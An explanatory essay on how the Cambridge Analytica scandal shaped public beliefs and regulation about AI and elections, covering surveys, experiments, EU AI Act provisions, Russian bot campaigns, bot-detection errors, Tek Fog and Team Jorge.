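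Kelley and colleagues also asked an open question about how people felt when they heard "artificial intelligence". About 30% of Americans expressed worry, compared with 9% of Indians and 14% of South Koreans. These differences are probably exaggerated, because the online panels over-represented city dwellers in poorer countries and Indian panels are known for overly positive answers.

Coders sorted the replies into categories that the researchers had first developed from a pilot survey of 1,300 Americans in June 2018, when the scandal was still fresh. The worried categories include job loss, surveillance, "always listening" and AI taking over, but none is about elections, propaganda or persuasion. "Skynet or Terminator" has its own category under "futuristic". Coders could have put an answer about manipulated voters under "danger" or "distrust", and asking how people feel about a technology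 is a poor way to find out what they think it can do. Still, it seems unlikely that many people had come to think of AI mainly as something that changes votes.

Respondents to the survey said they had most often learned about AI from social media (45%), followed by television reports (42%) and films or television shows (40%). Only 13% mentioned using products that contain it. Learning about AI from the media may help to explain why people imagine it as a kind of person. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021) concluded from surveys around the world that the public tends to anthropomorphise AI, while AI researchers do not.

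### Believing that other people are easily fooled

People may fear online manipulation without having noticed any effect on themselves. In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described the **third-person effect**, in which people expect a message to influence others more than themselves and act on that expectation. In one of his examples, Japanese forces dropped propaganda leaflets on a unit of Black American soldiers during the Second World War. The unit's white officers withdrew it the next day, although Davison knew of no sign that the leaflets had affected the soldiers.

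In surveys in Britain and the United States, published in 2023, Sacha Altay and Alberto Acerbi found that the best predictor of how dangerous people considered misinformation was the belief that others were more vulnerable to it than they were themselves. Beliefs about strangers mattered more than beliefs about family and friends. People who were more worried were also more willing to like and share alarming stories about misinformation. The surveys were correlational, so worry may come first and make other people seem gullible.

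Recent polling on AI and elections fits the pattern. Public First, a research and polling company, found that 71% of Americans were worried that AI-generated content could be used to manipulate an election, while 46% were not confident that they could spot such content. So at least a quarter of Americans were worried about manipulation without saying that they doubted their own ability to spot it. Some of them may have been right to hold both views, because a person who is good at spotting fakes can reasonably worry about people who are not.

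If the effect is real, people's own experience may do little to weaken their belief in the Cambridge Analytica story. Somebody who has seen hundreds of political advertisements and never changed their vote has decent evidence that such advertising is weak, but they are likely to conclude that they are unusually hard to persuade. Their belief in the story then depends as much on other people being easy to persuade as on the technology being powerful, so learning that the firm's algorithms were ordinary may not change it.

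### Do campaign scandals make people want to restrict AI?

Experiments can get around the missing baseline, because researchers can tell a random half of a group about a scandal and compare the two halves. The closest test of whether political scandals affect opinions on AI in general is *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025). It reports three studies with more than 7,600 Americans, run between April and June 2024 with predictions registered beforehand.

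The first was a survey of 1,199 people, who rated uses of AI that campaigns had tried. Fake social media posts that seem to come from supporters worried 76%, and deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, video or audio) attacking an opponent worried 72%. Using AI to predict which voters would respond to a campaign, the use closest to Cambridge Analytica's, worried 56%, fewer than the 63% worried by having AI write emails and speeches. More than half of respondents also thought that this kind of prediction was not how campaigns should behave.

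For the second study, the researchers divided 1,985 people into four groups at random. One read nothing. The others read a short text saying that candidates from all parties used AI, with a different example in each:

- **Deception:** making videos of opponents saying or doing things that never happened.
- **Operations:** writing emails, speeches and policy documents.
- **Outreach:** analysing consumer data, online activity and voting histories to send each voter a personalised message.

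Everybody then said whether they supported an immediate but temporary ban on building, training or using powerful AI. Support was 29% in the group that read nothing and 38% in the group that read about fake videos. The margin of error puts the true difference between 3 and 15 points. This is a remarkable result for one paragraph about campaign videos, since the ban would also stop uses of powerful AI unrelated to politics.

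The effects on other measures were smaller. People who had read about deception felt slightly more strongly that AI was reducing their control over their lives, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. But on a three-question index of support for regulating AI in general, which included the ban and strict government supervision, the difference of 0.20 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). The evidence of a spill-over into AI policy therefore depends on the measure used.

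The outreach text is the most relevant to Cambridge Analytica because it describes roughly what Alexander Nix was selling, without the personality scores. About 31% of the people who read it supported a ban, only two points more than in the group that read nothing. Its readers were also less worried about AI in campaigns, by about half a point on the seven-point scale. The text was favorable and gave the example of a young parent who receives information about education reform. Readers would probably have reacted differently if it had described the same technique in terms of stolen data and "psychological warfare".

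For the third study, Jungherr and colleagues recruited about 1,480 Democrats, 1,480 Republicans and 1,480 independents. Some in each group read that Republican candidates had made fake videos with AI, some read the same about Democratic candidates, and the rest read nothing. The table shows how much each text changed support for the ban.

| Respondents | After reading about Republican deception | After reading about Democratic deception |
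|---|---|---|
| Democrats | +12 points | +7 points |
| Independents | +4 (not significant) | +3 (not significant) |
| Republicans | 0 (not significant) | +5 (not significant) |

Only Democrats clearly changed their minds, and their views shifted most when the other party was to blame. Jungherr and colleagues treat this study as confirming the second, which is a generous reading, though none of the six estimates is negative. Neither party lost popularity, even among its opponents. The researchers worry that campaigns could benefit from deceptive AI while the public directs its anger at the technology.

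Cambridge Analytica worked for Republicans, so the 12-point figure suggests that Democrats were the most likely to carry their anger over to AI in 2018. But we can't infer the size of the effect that year from an experiment run in 2024, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar.

The experiments also measured opinions within minutes of the reading. They are good evidence of **priming**, in which bringing a subject to mind changes the answers people give just afterwards, but they do not show that the new opinions would last a week. Jungherr and colleagues argue that real scandals might have larger effects because people come across them repeatedly, in pictures and in conversation. That is plausible, but a longer scandal also gives people time to hear the other side and lose interest.

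People may support a ban because they think AI can control voters or because they don't trust politicians with it, so that support doesn't show what they believe AI can do, either.

### Improper or powerful?

A newer experiment helps separate these two reasons. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain in February and March 2026. Each person named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to talk to them about it. The campaign would use either a human or an AI chatbot, and would aim either to inform or to persuade them.

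The researchers did not find that AI amplified people's negative reactions to attempts at persuasion. They had predicted that it would, as we would expect if people thought AI was unusually good at changing minds. In the United States, the separate effects of AI and persuasion added up. In Britain, for four of the six outcomes, learning that the contact came from AI made less difference when the purpose was persuasion.

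The size of the effects also suggests that people objected mainly to the use of AI, not to its power. Americans' sense that the campaign threatened their freedom to make up their own minds rose by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale when the campaign had a persuasive purpose, but by only 0.19 when it used AI. In Britain the figures were 0.79 and 0.27. But in both countries, AI had a larger effect than persuasive purpose on agreement with the statement "This kind of outreach is not how campaigns should operate". People also thought worse of the organisations that used chatbots, though they were no less willing to take part in the conversation.

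The evidence is indirect, because nobody was asked to predict whether the chatbot would change their mind or anyone else's. Respondents were also imagining a conversation about an issue they cared about deeply, and may have felt sure they wouldn't change their minds. People tend to think media influences others more than themselves (the third-person effect), so respondents might have expected the chatbot to be more persuasive if it were talking to a stranger.

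In both countries, people who already considered AI risky reacted more strongly against campaigns that used it. Some may have formed that view while reading about Cambridge Analytica in 2018, and others from watching *The Terminator*, losing work to a chatbot, or reading about AI research. A survey taken now cannot separate these influences, and without a baseline from before March 2018, the size of any lasting change in what people believed AI could do probably cannot be measured.

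## 2018 to 2026: what legislators and regulators did

Laws and official reports are easier to trace than public beliefs because they are dated and usually include reasons. Some of the measures that people connect with Cambridge Analytica name the firm, while for others people infer the connection from the subject or timing. The measures also rely on different claims about the firm. A legislator can want to stop companies taking people's data without believing that the data changed any votes.

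The European Union adopted its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of Cambridge Analytica. The law is easy to mistake for a response to the scandal because it took effect on 25 May 2018, ten weeks after the story broke.

### Zuckerberg offers AI as the cure

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, testified before two Senate committees on 10 April 2018. The senators' opening remarks were mostly about privacy, but Dianne Feinstein, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, also said that Cambridge Analytica had used the data to create "a psychological welfare tool to influence United States elections", according to the official Senate record. "Welfare" is presumably a transcription error for "warfare", the word in The Observer's headline three weeks earlier. Feinstein also cited Alexander Nix's boast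 that the firm had run Trump's whole digital campaign and that its data had informed all the strategy. Six weeks before the hearing, Nix had told MPs that the firm had no time to build personality profiling into that campaign.

Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, was more cautious. He said that the effectiveness of these tactics "can be debated", and pointed out that Obama's 2012 campaign had built an app that used the same Facebook feature to collect data on its users' friends. He still thought that the existing privacy rules no longer worked and needed to change.

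Feinstein did not call the firm's tool AI, but Zuckerberg used the term for Facebook's own software, which he offered as a remedy. He referred to AI about 23 times in five hours, according to The Washington Post's *Mark Zuckerberg believes AI will fix Facebook, but he can’t say how*. He told the senators that AI would need five to ten years to master the nuances of hate speech, but that it was already good at finding fake accounts and terrorist propaganda.

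Journalists exaggerated Zuckerberg's most impressive figure as they repeated it. He said that of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material Facebook took down, AI systems flagged 99% before any human saw it. Scientific American's *Can AI Really Solve Facebook’s Problems?* instead said that the algorithms find and delete 99% of the propaganda those groups post. If the groups posted 1,000 items and Facebook removed 100, 99 of which the software flagged first, Zuckerberg's statement would be true, but 900 items would still be online. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that monitors extremists, replied that it still regularly found such material on Facebook, which is compatible with what he had said.

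AI had little to do with the scandal that brought Mark Zuckerberg to Washington. In his written statement, *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* (2018), he proposed to prevent another Cambridge Analytica by giving apps less data, auditing those that had already taken a lot, and banning offenders. He mentioned AI only in the next part, on Russian interference, where he credited it with finding fake accounts from Macedonia before a Senate election in Alabama. Software that detects fake accounts could not have stopped Kogan, whose app collected data that Facebook's system allowed it to collect.

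### The British inquiries

Elizabeth Denham, the UK Information Commissioner, began looking into political data in March 2017 after an article in The Observer, and met Cambridge Analytica during that first review. She published her policy recommendations in July 2018 in her office's report *Democracy disrupted?* She answered the title's question by writing that data analytics was "beginning to have a profound effect", because some groups of voters were starting to have information that others lacked.

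That is a claim about who sees which message, and it could be true even if no message persuaded anybody. Denham's answer did not mention anyone changing their vote. But few people who read "profound effect" below a headline about disrupted democracy would have understood it so narrowly. Her office did not tell Parliament until two years later that the firm's methods were familiar.

Much of the report was about ordinary political parties. Some had bought lifestyle data or marketing lists from brokers without properly informing the people concerned, and some used software to guess voters' ethnicity and age from their names. Denham wrote to 11 parties demanding changes. She asked the government for a statutory code of practice on personal data in campaigns, and called for an "ethical pause" before campaigners made more use of new technologies. She listed seven trends in campaigning that the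 think tank Demos had identified. Psychographic techniques, AI that targets voters and AI that writes content were separate items, a distinction most press coverage had not made.

Denham's office ordered SCL Elections to deal properly with a request from David Carroll, an American professor who wanted to know what data it held about him. It also fined Facebook £500,000, then the maximum, according to Maastricht University's *ICO’s report updates investigation into the use of data analytics*. Facebook's 2017 revenue was about $40 billion, so it earned the amount of the fine in under ten minutes. The GDPR raised the limit to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which for Facebook would have been about $1.6 billion, but the harvesting happened before the law took effect.

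In their interim report of July 2018, MPs on the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee warned of a democratic crisis founded on the manipulation of personal data, as summarised in SCL's *Commons Select Committee’s Interim Report on Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2018). (This SCL is a society for technology lawyers, unrelated to SCL Group.) According to Research Live's *Fake news and data manipulation threatening democracy, says DCMS report*, the MPs thought that relentless targeting with partisan views that "play to the fears and prejudices of people" was arguably more invasive than obviously false information. They said its purpose was to influence how people vote. Such targeting can fail, but the word "crisis" is hard to justify unless much of it succeeds.

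The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee heard from more regulators and from the government. It also invited parliamentarians from nine countries to a joint session, according to the lawyer Julian Wilkins. In its final report of February 2019, the committee backed Denham's view that the law should protect inferred data, such as a predicted personality, as strongly as the facts people give about themselves. This proposal relied only on the well-supported claim that companies were profiling people. The MPs did not need to show that the scores were accurate, because a wrong inference can also do harm, for example if a lender relies on it.

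### The American penalties and California's privacy act

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation of Facebook in 2018 because of the Cambridge Analytica allegations, The Washington Times (2019) reported. On 24 July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion fine, about six and a half weeks of Facebook's 2017 revenue. The charge was that Facebook had broken an order it had agreed to in 2012, before Cambridge Analytica existed. The FTC alleged that Facebook had used deceptive settings to share people's information with apps their friends had downloaded, and had done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules. The same day, the FTC announced its action against Cambridge Analytica, which it described as "related, but separate".

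Both cases were about deception, so the commissioners did not have to decide whether the firm's profiles worked. Rohit Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against the Facebook settlement, raised the question of power in his dissent. He thought the settlement left the company's advertising business intact, and in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) he called Cambridge Analytica's profiling and targeting "a small-scale reflection of Facebook's own". Kogan had made a similar point to the Senate, arguing that Facebook's own tools would have served SCL better than his scores. This is a good reason to worry more about Facebook than about the consultancy, but a comparison of size does not show how strongly either influenced anyone.

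California passed a general privacy law in 2018, but Congress did not. The findings at the start of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 375* (2018) describe Cambridge Analytica as "a data mining firm" that misused the personal data of tens of millions of people, and note that congressional hearings followed. The legislators did not mention AI or votes. The harms they listed included fraud, identity theft, harassment and emotional stress. They also listed "a consumer's personality" among the things a business may know, which was the closest they came to Nix's sales pitch.

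The push for the bill began before the scandal, when campaigners proposed a similar law for Californians to vote on directly. They sent the state an amended draft on 17 November 2017, four months before the scandal broke (Clarip's *Proposed California Consumer Privacy Rights Act Text* reproduces it). The initiative gathered 625,000 signatures. Companies including Google and Facebook were ready to spend, by some accounts, as much as $100 million to defeat it, according to IVN's *California Legislature Passes Most Sweeping Privacy Protection in Country* (2018). Legislators avoided that fight by unanimously passing their own bill, on condition that the campaigners withdrew the initiative. The scandal may have made it harder for companies to object, but the legislators claimed only that it had "heightened" people's desire for privacy.

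The California act let people ask a business what information it had about them, have that information deleted, and stop the business from selling it. These rights would have been of limited use to the friends of Kogan's quiz-takers, who did not know he had their data and so had no reason to ask him.

### A capability claim in official language

Governments endorsed the strongest version of the claim in February 2019. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, then had 47 member states. Its decision-making body, the Committee of Ministers, adopted the *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2019) five days before the Commons committee published its final report. The ministers said that machine learning tools were becoming able to "influence emotions and thoughts", sometimes subliminally, as well as to predict people's choices.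 They warned that people could use the tools to "manipulate and control" social and political behaviour.

The ministers turned the claim that profiling changed votes into a general statement about machine learning. They cited no study to support it. Kosinski's research on Facebook likes supports the part about prediction. The best evidence on influence at that time was Kalla and Broockman's estimate that campaigning had zero persuasive effect in general elections, and a few trials of ads that sold beauty products and games. The ministers conceded that the effects "remain underexplored" but added that they "cannot be underestimated". People can easily underestimate or overestimate an effect that nobody has measured.

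The declaration doesn't name Cambridge Analytica, but a link to the firm is a fairly safe inference. Less than a year after the scandal, the ministers wrote about profiles, individual vulnerabilities and micro-targeting in elections, which were the themes of the coverage. They also said that the dangers had "only recently become apparent". The declaration created no legal duties, but the Council publicised it in *Algorithmic processes risk being used to manipulate social and political behaviours* (2019), a press notice that repeated the passage on emotions and thoughts and left out the admission that the effects were underexplored.

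In the Yale Journal of Law and Technology, Karl Manheim and Lyric Kaplan wrote that voter manipulation by Cambridge Analytica, along with Russian interference, had played a large part in Americans' loss of confidence in government. As evidence of the loss, they cited The Economist's Democracy Index for 2017. Most Americans first heard of the firm in March 2018, so any effect it had on the 2017 index would have had to come before they knew about it. Manheim and Kaplan used the example to argue for national regulation of AI.

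The ministers also asked governments to help distinguish permissible persuasion from unacceptable manipulation. They suggested that manipulation might be influence that is subliminal or exploits people's vulnerabilities. Two years later the European Commission proposed banning AI practices in much the same two categories, although this does not prove that its drafters borrowed them.

### The AI Act reaches elections

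The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. The Act bans a few practices and allows "high-risk" systems if their makers and users meet certain requirements. The first ban in the 2021 proposal covered AI that used "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The second covered AI that exploited vulnerabilities that a group had because of age or disability.

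Neither ban clearly covered elections, because being persuaded to vote for the wrong candidate is not obviously a physical or psychological harm. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, had a heading for "administration of justice and democratic processes", but the only use listed under it concerned courts. The proposal also had no rules for general-purpose models, which can write, translate or hold a conversation on almost any subject.

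The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with a broader ban. The final wording, quoted in European Partnership for Democracy's *Is election integrity integral to the Artificial Intelligence Act?*, adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to subliminal ones, covers groups as well as individuals, and requires "significant harm" of any kind. But the ban also became harder to apply in one respect, because the technique must impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so cause them to make one they would not otherwise have made.

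The European Parliament introduced the Act's provision on elections. On 11 May 2022 Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, the two members in charge of the bill, presented a report that added AI used by parties or politicians to influence people's votes to the high-risk list, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*. The full Parliament voted for a version of this in June 2023 (Pingen 2023, *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act*). It became point 8(b) of Annex III, which covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. The point excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for organising a campaign.

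Recital 62, one of the introductory paragraphs giving reasons for the law, gives the aim as addressing undue outside interference with the right to vote, and harm to democracy and the rule of law. Neither the recital nor point 8(b) names Cambridge Analytica. Members of the Parliament knew the case, since they had passed a resolution on Facebook and the firm in October 2018. But "outside interference" describes Russian influence operations at least as well as a consultancy that the candidate has hired, and the reports of the 2022 and 2023 steps do not quote either sponsor mentioning the firm.

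The rules for general-purpose models came even later. At the same meeting in May 2022, Tudorache told makers of general-purpose AI that they "need not worry" about a regulatory burden. ChatGPT appeared six months later. By June 2023 the Parliament wanted the makers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products, to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law before release.

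The final Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them and summarise their training data. Makers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice sets out how. Legislators wrote these rules for models, which can converse with voters, after they had written a rule for software that sways voters.

### The rules on political advertising

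In March 2024 the EU also adopted Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, whose main rules have applied since October 2025. Anyone who uses personal data to target political advertisements online must have collected the data from the person concerned and must have that person's explicit consent to use it for political advertising. The regulation bans targeting these advertisements by using sensitive data, such as religion or political opinions, to profile people, even with their consent.

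The regulation does not name Cambridge Analytica either, but it would have ruled out most of what Kogan and the firm did. The quiz-takers had consented after a false promise, their friends had not consented at all, and some of the likes in the firm's partisanship model were evidence of people's religion or politics. A regulator could establish all this without determining whether the advertisements had worked.

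### Would the AI Act cover Cambridge Analytica's system?

Cambridge Analytica itself would be outside the Act, because a London company that targets American voters neither sells its system in the EU nor uses the output there. A useful test is a hypothetical company that offers the same service to a party in an EU country. It would score people's personalities from their Facebook likes, build audiences from the scores, and match advertisements to each audience.

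The ban on manipulation probably would not apply. The burglar advertisement that Nix showed in New York was not subliminal, since anyone could see what it was about. A regulator might call it purposefully manipulative, but would have to show that it had impaired voters' judgement and caused a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that significant harm was likely. Persuasion effects in experiments on political advertising are so small that this would be very hard to prove about any particular voter. The second ban covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation, which do not include neuroticism. A third ban covers systems that infer political opinions from biometric data, such as faces, but not from likes.

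Analysts at the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of organisations that support democracy, also thought that significant harm from election systems would be very difficult to prove. But they gave the Cambridge Analytica scandal as an example of AI affecting election results, and judged harm from similar systems "likely" because there were precedents. There are precedents for taking data and profiling voters, but not for changing a result. The analysts wanted a better law, and they accepted Nix's claim while explaining why the existing one was weak.

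Point 8(b) is easier to apply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for comment on 19 May, treat a system as high-risk under this point only if its purpose is to influence an election or people's voting and people are directly exposed to its output.

Our imaginary company's own sales claims would meet the first condition. The condition depends on the purpose the seller gives the system, including in its advertising. The Commission calls the actual result "immaterial", so the company could not defend itself with studies showing that its methods were useless. The Commission sensibly reasons that regulators must classify a system before anyone uses it, when no evidence of its effects exists. The drawback is that a company that exaggerates falls under the rules even if its product is useless, while a company that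 has an effective product but claims less for it may argue that it only provides analysis.

A regulator would first have to decide whether the product is AI at all. In a footnote on voting advice apps, the Commission explains that a tool limited to rules or purely statistical matching, without "adaptive or inferential features", would not count. The model in the 2013 Cambridge paper was a weighted sum of 100 numbers, but a computer had learned the weights from examples, and the result was an inference about people outside those examples. A company could argue either side, and a regulator would probably look at the whole product rather than one formula.

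The second condition, direct exposure, is the difficult one because voters see only advertisements, never their personality scores. The table applies the draft to the kinds of work that Cambridge Analytica did or offered, and to Facebook's own feed for comparison.

| Part of the service | Who receives the output | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which voters see which political advertisement | Voters | High-risk: the draft lists AI that optimises the targeting and delivery of political advertising |
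| Personality scores delivered to a campaign as a data file | Campaign staff | Uncertain: it depends on whether the scores only inform staff or feed the targeting |
| Models that help plan where a candidate should travel | Campaign staff | Not high-risk: the draft treats scheduling rallies as logistics |
| A social network's general feed, which also shows political posts | The network's users | Not high-risk: its purpose is not to influence elections |

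The second row matters most because it describes the real scheme, in which Kogan's company produced the scores and SCL, a separate company, used them. The Commission excludes research agencies whose only function is to inform the public or other interested parties. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) warns that "Cambridge Analytica-style" systems might be excluded in the same way, and recommends that the final guidelines cover analysis that feeds directly into messages to voters.

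The draft partly answers this question. The Commission treats AI systems that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system, so companies cannot escape the rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. Adding a person to the process does not help either, because human involvement does not change a system's purpose. Kogan's contract with a company called SCL Elections required him to match the scores to voter records, so the argument that he was only providing information would be weak. A pollster who sold similar scores with no particular customer in mind would have a much better case.

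Under the Act, makers of systems that play only a minor role can sometimes claim an exemption from the high-risk rules, but not if the system profiles people, as this one would. So if the targeting and scoring came as a package, the Act would very probably cover it.

Chopra had called the consultancy a small copy of Facebook, but under this clause the Commission would regulate it more strictly than Facebook (last row of the table). The draft acknowledges that general feeds can influence political opinions in practice, but excludes them because they were not designed to do so. Facebook's software for delivering political advertisements is harder to classify, because the draft covers specialised systems that recommend such advertisements. Other EU laws, including the Digital Services Act, regulate the large platforms.

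The same distinction applies to newer technology. A campaign chatbot that argues with voters to win their support is high-risk, but a general-purpose chatbot with sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice, is not. Software that drafts slogans and advertisements is also not high-risk if party staff review the text and send it themselves. The rule therefore covers choosing who sees what, the part of campaigning for which Cambridge Analytica was famous, but leaves out much of the writing. Yet tailoring did not make GPT-4's messages more persuasive in the 2024 experiment, and if AI makes campaigns more persuasive mainly by writing better arguments, much of its effect could come from software the rule does not cover.

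High-risk systems remain legal, but their makers must assess and reduce the risks, arrange for human oversight, and make sure that the system performs accurately and as intended. They must also tell customers how accurate it is. That might have been the most awkward duty for Nix, because his scores correctly placed about 60% of people in the upper or lower half of a trait, and clients who knew this might have wanted to pay less.

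None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 so that companies would have guidance and technical standards first. The Parliament backed the delay in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45 (European Parliament press notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The draft guidelines use the new date (WSGR Data Advisor, *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act*, 2026), and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The duties for makers of new general-purpose models, which legislators added last, have applied since August 2025. France is due to elect a president in spring 2027, and a company selling voter profiles there will have to comply with the GDPR and the political advertising rules, but not yet with point 8(b).

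## 2017 to 2026: bots, fake apps and deepfakes in later election scares

Russian interference became the largest election scare after Cambridge Analytica, and later scares involved secret apps, fake recordings and chatbots. Most resembled the Cambridge Analytica story, in which somebody selling or leaking a hidden technical system made claims about its power, the press covered them widely, and little evidence showed that the system changed votes. Some of the operations were real, though, and one scare led to the cancellation of an election.

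The fear that new media can manipulate the public is also older than Facebook. In Nieman Lab's *Cambridge Analytica, Trump, and the new old fear of manipulating the masses* (2017), the historian Heidi Tworek compared the alarm about the firm with the alarm over *The War of the Worlds*, a 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. Newspapers reported a national panic, and the psychologist Hadley Cantril later claimed that at least 1.2 million of some 6 million listeners were frightened or excited. But Cantril had picked his interviewees for their severe reactions, and only a few hundred people had phoned newspapers, radio stations or the emergency services to check. Newspapers also had a commercial reason to make radio, their new rival, look dangerous. Tworek adds that people who heard about the broadcast second-hand were much more likely to panic than people who had listened to it.

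### Russian accounts and "bot armies"

The Internet Research Agency, which had close links to the Russian government, paid people to pose as Americans on social media during the 2016 campaign. In 2017 Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users might have seen Russian material over two years, and Twitter counted 288 million views in ten weeks. Much of the coverage called the accounts "bots", meaning accounts run by software, and "bot army" became a common phrase.

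American investigators documented the operation in detail, but its effect was much less certain. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,496 American Twitter users whom YouGov had interviewed in April and October 2016 and again after the election. The study collected the posts that accounts followed by these people had sent in the eight months before the vote, then looked for posts from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

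By this measure some 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents.

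The details don't fit the idea of a bot army very well either. About 1% of the Russian accounts, successful impostors with real American fans, supplied 89% of the Russian content in people's feeds. Most of it arrived because ordinary users had retweeted it.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure to the Russian Twitter campaign and changes in people's views on eight policy issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. They estimated that votes shifted 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. They compared such figures with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, one of his narrowest wins. That comparison overstates the campaign's possible effect, because everyone in the sample used Twitter and only about 21% of American adults did. If Twitter users voted at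 the same rate as other people, a shift of 0.78 points among them would be about 0.16 points of the whole electorate. Even if all those voters had switched from Clinton, the margin would have moved by only about 0.33 points. That is more than Trump's margin in Michigan, about 0.2 points, but less than his margin in any other state he won, and he would still have won the presidency without Michigan.

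The study has limits. The researchers did not randomly assign people to see the Russian posts, so those who saw many of them may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. They also could not tell which posts in a feed a person had read, and they studied only Twitter. Russian hackers also stole emails from Democrats and had them published during the campaign, which filled the news for weeks. The leaked emails are more likely than the fake accounts to have changed votes, but a study of tweets cannot measure their effect.

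The public remembered the claim that Russia had swung the election with bots. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, since doubts about the 2016 result could have made people readier to believe claims of fraud in 2020. This is conjecture, but it matches Tworek's observation about the radio play, because people who had never seen a Russian post could still be alarmed by reports about the campaign.

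### Counting bots

Many claims about bot armies relied on software that guesses whether an account is automated. The best known was Botometer, which scored each Twitter account on how much it behaved like a bot. Researchers then had to choose the score above which they would count an account as a bot.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer over three months on 4,134 accounts, in English and German, that others had already verified as bots or humans. The scores were imprecise, more so in German, and changed over time, so the same account could be classified as a bot one month and a human the next. They concluded that many studies must have mistaken people for bots and bots for people.

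A bot detector with a modest error rate can greatly overcount bots, because most accounts belong to people. Suppose 500 of 10,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 80% of the bots but wrongly flags 10% of the people. It flags 400 bots and 950 people, so about 70% of the flagged accounts belong to people. The researcher reports that 13.5% of the accounts are bots, when the true figure is 5%.

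Using several bot detectors helps only if they detect the same thing. *Insights into elections*, a study of tweets about the 2018 American midterms, used three. Two gave scores that needed a cut-off, and the third matched accounts against an archive of bots it had already found. A reader would need to know the detector and the cut-off to make sense of a headline about the share of bots in a debate, and few headlines had room for either.

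### Tek Fog

The Indian news site The Wire reported in January 2022 that people working for the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) were using a secret app called Tek Fog. The app supposedly let one operator run many accounts, push topics into Twitter's trending list, take over inactive WhatsApp accounts and send automated abuse to journalists. The story began with an anonymous Twitter user who claimed to be a disgruntled worker in the party's online operation. This user sent screenshots and screen recordings, but the reporters never got to use the app themselves.

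India's Editors Guild asked the Supreme Court to order an inquiry, opposition politicians demanded a debate, and newspapers abroad covered the story. The two companies that The Wire had linked to the app denied any involvement. The government said it had searched the main app stores and found nothing, but this was a poor test because a secret propaganda tool would be unlikely to appear in a public app store.

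In October 2022 The Wire retracted a different series, about Facebook's owner Meta, after outsiders showed that documents behind it were probably fabricated. One researcher had worked on both that series and the Tek Fog investigation. The Wire filed a police complaint against him and took the Tek Fog stories off its site, and nobody has since produced a copy of the app.

Tek Fog fits the pattern better than Cambridge Analytica, which at least had software. Reporters had described coordinated abuse by BJP supporters for years before 2022, and most of what they described needed only volunteers and WhatsApp groups. The Wire's story attributed such abuse to an app instead, and when that story was discredited, it became easier to dismiss the earlier reports too.

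### Team Jorge

In February 2023 a consortium of about 30 news organisations, brought together by the non-profit Forbidden Stories, exposed an Israeli group that sold election interference. Its leader, Tal Hanan, used the name "Jorge". Three reporters filmed his sales pitch while posing as agents for a client who wanted to delay an election in Africa. Hanan told them his team had worked on 33 presidential-level campaigns, and that 27 had succeeded. He also showed them software called AIMS, which he said controlled more than 30,000 fake social media profiles.

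The reporters tested the AIMS software by asking Hanan to spread a false rumour about the death of an emu named Emmanuel, and the fake profiles spread it. Reporters traced AIMS accounts to campaigns in about 20 countries, many of them over commercial disputes, and Meta removed accounts that it linked to the software. Hanan also appeared to break into the Telegram accounts of political operatives in Kenya in front of the undercover team. He denied any wrongdoing.

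This time the hidden system existed, and the reporters got the seller to demonstrate it, which nobody had managed with Cambridge Analytica in 2017. Hanan's record of 27 victories doesn't show that his work won elections, because a consultant who works mostly for favourites will have a good record even if he does nothing, and Hanan gave no comparison. The Guardian, one of the outlets involved, also published emails suggesting that he had worked alongside Cambridge Analytica in Nigeria's 2015 election. The 30,000 fake profiles made the better headline, but hacking a rival's messages is a crime that can damage a campaign whether or not the profiles persuade anyone.

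### A fake recording in Slovakia

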